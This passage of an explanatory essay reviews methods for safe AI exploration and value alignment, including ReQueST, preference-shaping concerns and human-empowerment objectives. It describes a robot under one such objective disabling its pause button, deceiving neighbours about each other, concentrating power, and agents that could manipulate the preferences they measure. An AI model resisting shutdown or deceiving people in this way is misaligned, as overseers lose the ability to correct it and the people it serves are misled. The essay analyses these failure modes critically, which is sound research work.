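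Designers could prompt the vision-language model to judge whether a scene is acceptable instead of whether it is interesting. This would help catch obvious damage. The model's training data covers far more of the world than the agent's experience, so the model could also recognise some dangers new to the agent. But a picture of shredded paper doesn't show whether the owner wanted it shredded. The model's judgement would reflect what people generally accept, which might differ from what the owner accepts.

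In the published experiments, an ordinary curious agent usually collected the pictures before SENSEI's vision-language model compared them. If that agent had been exploring the owner's building, the papers might already be gone by the time the model made its comparisons.

### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues first posted in 2019, directs the agent's curiosity at people's preferences and uses imagined rollouts to learn about them. A world model trained on existing data generates these short rollouts. A person watches them and labels them with rewards, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only once the networks predict well.

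The method chooses which rollouts to show so that the answers will be informative. It looks for:

- behaviour on which the reward networks disagree;
- behaviour they expect the person to like, which reveals mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit;
- behaviour they expect the person to dislike;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has seen so far.

Suppose again that the agent thinks the papers are equally likely to be rubbish or a life's work.

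| Plan | Learned about the machine | Learned about the owner's wishes | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the machine and watch the owner | 2 bits | 1 bit | Shredded |
| Show the owner an imagined clip of the shredding | 0 bits | 1 bit | Intact |

Showing the owner the clip can reveal whether they mind, but not the machine's rule, because the world model hasn't learned it. PEBBLE's agent had to shred something before its teacher could object, whereas with ReQueST the teacher can object before anything is shredded. Unlike a purely curious agent, ReQueST's agent then acts on the answers by optimising the reward it learned from them.

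Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in a navigation task and a racing game. In 2022, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried it with real people, who trained an agent to collect objects in a simulated 3D world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Value learning can't come entirely before exploration, because the world model needs data before it can simulate anything. In the 2022 experiment, people supplied that data by moving around the environment safely. Such recordings contain few accidents, so the model may be worst at predicting the events people most need to judge. If the recordings never included the shredder running, the model might show the papers coming out in one piece. The owner would approve based on that prediction, and the agent would destroy the papers.

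People's answers may also depend on how the agent asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. An agent that selects clips for how informative they are also selects what its owner thinks about, so it could change the preferences it is trying to measure.

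Kanwal and Tran propose restricting how an AI may influence people over time. One condition is that people still endorse what happened when they look back on it. An agent that could change what people want might satisfy this condition by making them approve of whatever it had done, which is presumably why Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation. They offer a mathematical sketch and no experiments, so it isn't clear how an agent would measure whether it met their conditions.

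### Increasing people's options

A designer could reward the agent for the owner's empowerment, which doesn't require asking what the owner wants. While the papers exist, the owner can keep or destroy them, which is 1 bit of choice, and if the agent shredded them that would fall to 0 bits. The agent therefore leaves the shredder alone, and an owner who wants to get rid of the papers can start it.

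Cannell gives two reasons for having an AI maximize people's options rather than learn their values. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that the values that differ most from a desire for options are also the most likely to change, so an AI that fixed them in place could do lasting damage. He also thinks the design would need little new machinery. A selfish AI predicts possible futures, identifies itself in them and scores its own options, while an altruistic one does the same for other people. This similarity is also a risk, because a mistake about whose options to score would turn an altruistic AI into a selfish one.

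Du, Tiomkin and colleagues tested the idea in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), including in a study where people flew a simulated lunar lander with an assistant's help. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so they used a substitute, which Heitzig and Potham describe in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) as the variance of the final states a person would reach by acting at random. This works when actions have predictable results. On an icy floor, a person taking random steps would end up in more widely scattered places but have less control, so the substitute could rise while true empowerment fell.

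Myers and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the quantity from learned representations of states, which makes it practical in larger environments. Their tests included a simulated kitchen where the assistant had to help prepare meals. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a game of tag in which assistants protected a leader from opponents. Cannell reports that assistants rewarded for the leader's freedom of choice did better than those that learned through direct supervision, and suggests this was because the freedom-of-choice reward gave more frequent feedback.

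### Helping one person at another's expense

These experiments had one person or leader to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In grid worlds, assistants trained to empower one person sometimes greatly reduced the bystander's influence and reward. Training the assistant to empower both people reduced this problem, but the first person then received less reward.

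Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to prevent such trades with the way they add up power. They measure a person's power by the goals the person could achieve. For each possible goal, the agent estimates the chance that the person would reach it, with a discount for delay. It squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm:

power = log₂ Σ (chance of reaching the goal)²

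A person who can reliably achieve any of four goals has 2 bits. Squaring favours reliable options, so a choice between two certain results counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The agent then combines people's scores by minimising a penalty:

penalty = Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the agent objects to inequality. With ξ = 1, the value that the 2025 paper uses, the penalties work out as follows:

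| People's power in bits | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 0 | 1.125 |
| 1, 1 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 3, 3 and 0 | 1.25 |

The agent will not take away one person's last choice to benefit one other person, however large the benefit, but it will do so to benefit two others, because their combined gains outweigh the one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this limit. Protecting one person's last bit against any gains to a thousand others who start with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 10. Whoever chooses ξ is making a moral decision that is separate from measuring power.

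The 2025 paper includes a small test in a grid world, where one person is behind a locked door. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid contained no other people whose options the robot could reduce and nothing it could break. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

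### What the power metrics would encourage

Unlike ordinary empowerment, the metric takes account of people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an ideal menu of 19 options.

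| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

A robot maximising ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as it could, so stopping at 19 is an improvement. But a person who gets the wrong thing almost half the time might prefer fewer options.

The robot will also check before it carries out an order. In one example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. Acting at once gives a discounted chance of 0.891 of doing what the person wanted. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, but asking for two lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks once and then obeys. Byrnes worries that an AI devoted to people's options would never let them use any. The example partly answers this worry, because a goal the robot never lets someone reach adds nothing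 to that person's power.

Pausing the robot is more of a problem. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is helping and 90 while it is paused. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one in eleven steps. It usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed.

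The real limit may be much stricter. The proof appears to use a penalty that falls slowly as power rises, but under the objective defined earlier in the paper, each additional bit of power halves the penalty (when the aversion parameters are 1). Suppose the penalty is 1 when the robot has no pause button. A working button gives the person one more bit of choice, which lowers the penalty to 0.5 while the robot is running. Pausing the robot takes away 10 bits of help, which raises the penalty to 512. With these numbers, the robot would accept being paused only about one step in a thousand.

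People would probably want to pause the robot most often when it was behaving badly, which is when this objective would lead it to disable the button. The calculation also relies on the robot's estimate of how helpful it is, so a robot that wrongly thought it was indispensable would resist being paused for as long as it believed this. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume it has a small chance of malfunctioning or turning against people. They intend this mainly to discourage people from depending on the robot, but it might also give the robot a reason to keep the button working.

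They admit to other side effects:

- The robot might deceive people about each other. If two neighbours would each share a ladder only if the other shared a drill, it could tell both that the other had already agreed.
- It might gain more power than the people it helps. It could share all its research with them, for instance, but be the only one able to understand some of it.
- It might move power from one person to another, or from the present to the future.

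Heitzig and Potham leave open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the metric measures it. This defence is weak because it relies on the metric, which is itself in question. They acknowledge that the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, so they have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. To discourage deception, they suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts.

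None of this is a method for exploring safely. Both papers assume that the robot already has a good world model, and the 2026 paper leaves the training of that model to other work.

### Which objectives give preferences weight

Most of these methods leave the agent's objective indifferent to what the owner wants, including some that would protect the papers.

| Approach | What represents people | Do their preferences have weight? |
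|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Harms that designers listed | No, it restricts an indifferent objective |
| ExploreVLA | A fixed driving score | No, it restricts the curiosity bonus |
| Mentee | The mentor's choice of actions | No, unless the task reward refers to them |
| LeCun's fixed costs | Penalties that designers wrote | No, unless a penalty refers to them |
| OMNI and SENSEI | What people tend to find interesting | No |
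| ReQueST | Labels for imagined behaviour | Yes, through an estimate of the person's reward |
| Human empowerment | What people would be able to do | No, only their options count |

ReQueST is meant to maximise the reward that the person has in mind, but once the questions stop, the agent has only a record of what the person wanted when asked. If the owner later decides that the papers matter, the agent will not take this into account until somebody adds new labels.

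Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise that would give preferences some weight in a power metric: the robot could learn which goals a person is likely to have and count those more heavily. Suppose it must give someone reliable access to either a kitchen and a bedroom or three storerooms. If all five goals count equally, the storerooms score higher, at 1.58 bits to 1. If the robot has learned that the person is nine times as likely to want the kitchen or bedroom as a storeroom, it chooses the kitchen and bedroom. Relying more on what it has learned makes the robot more like an ordinary assistant, but also increases the harm it can do if it has learned the wrong thing.
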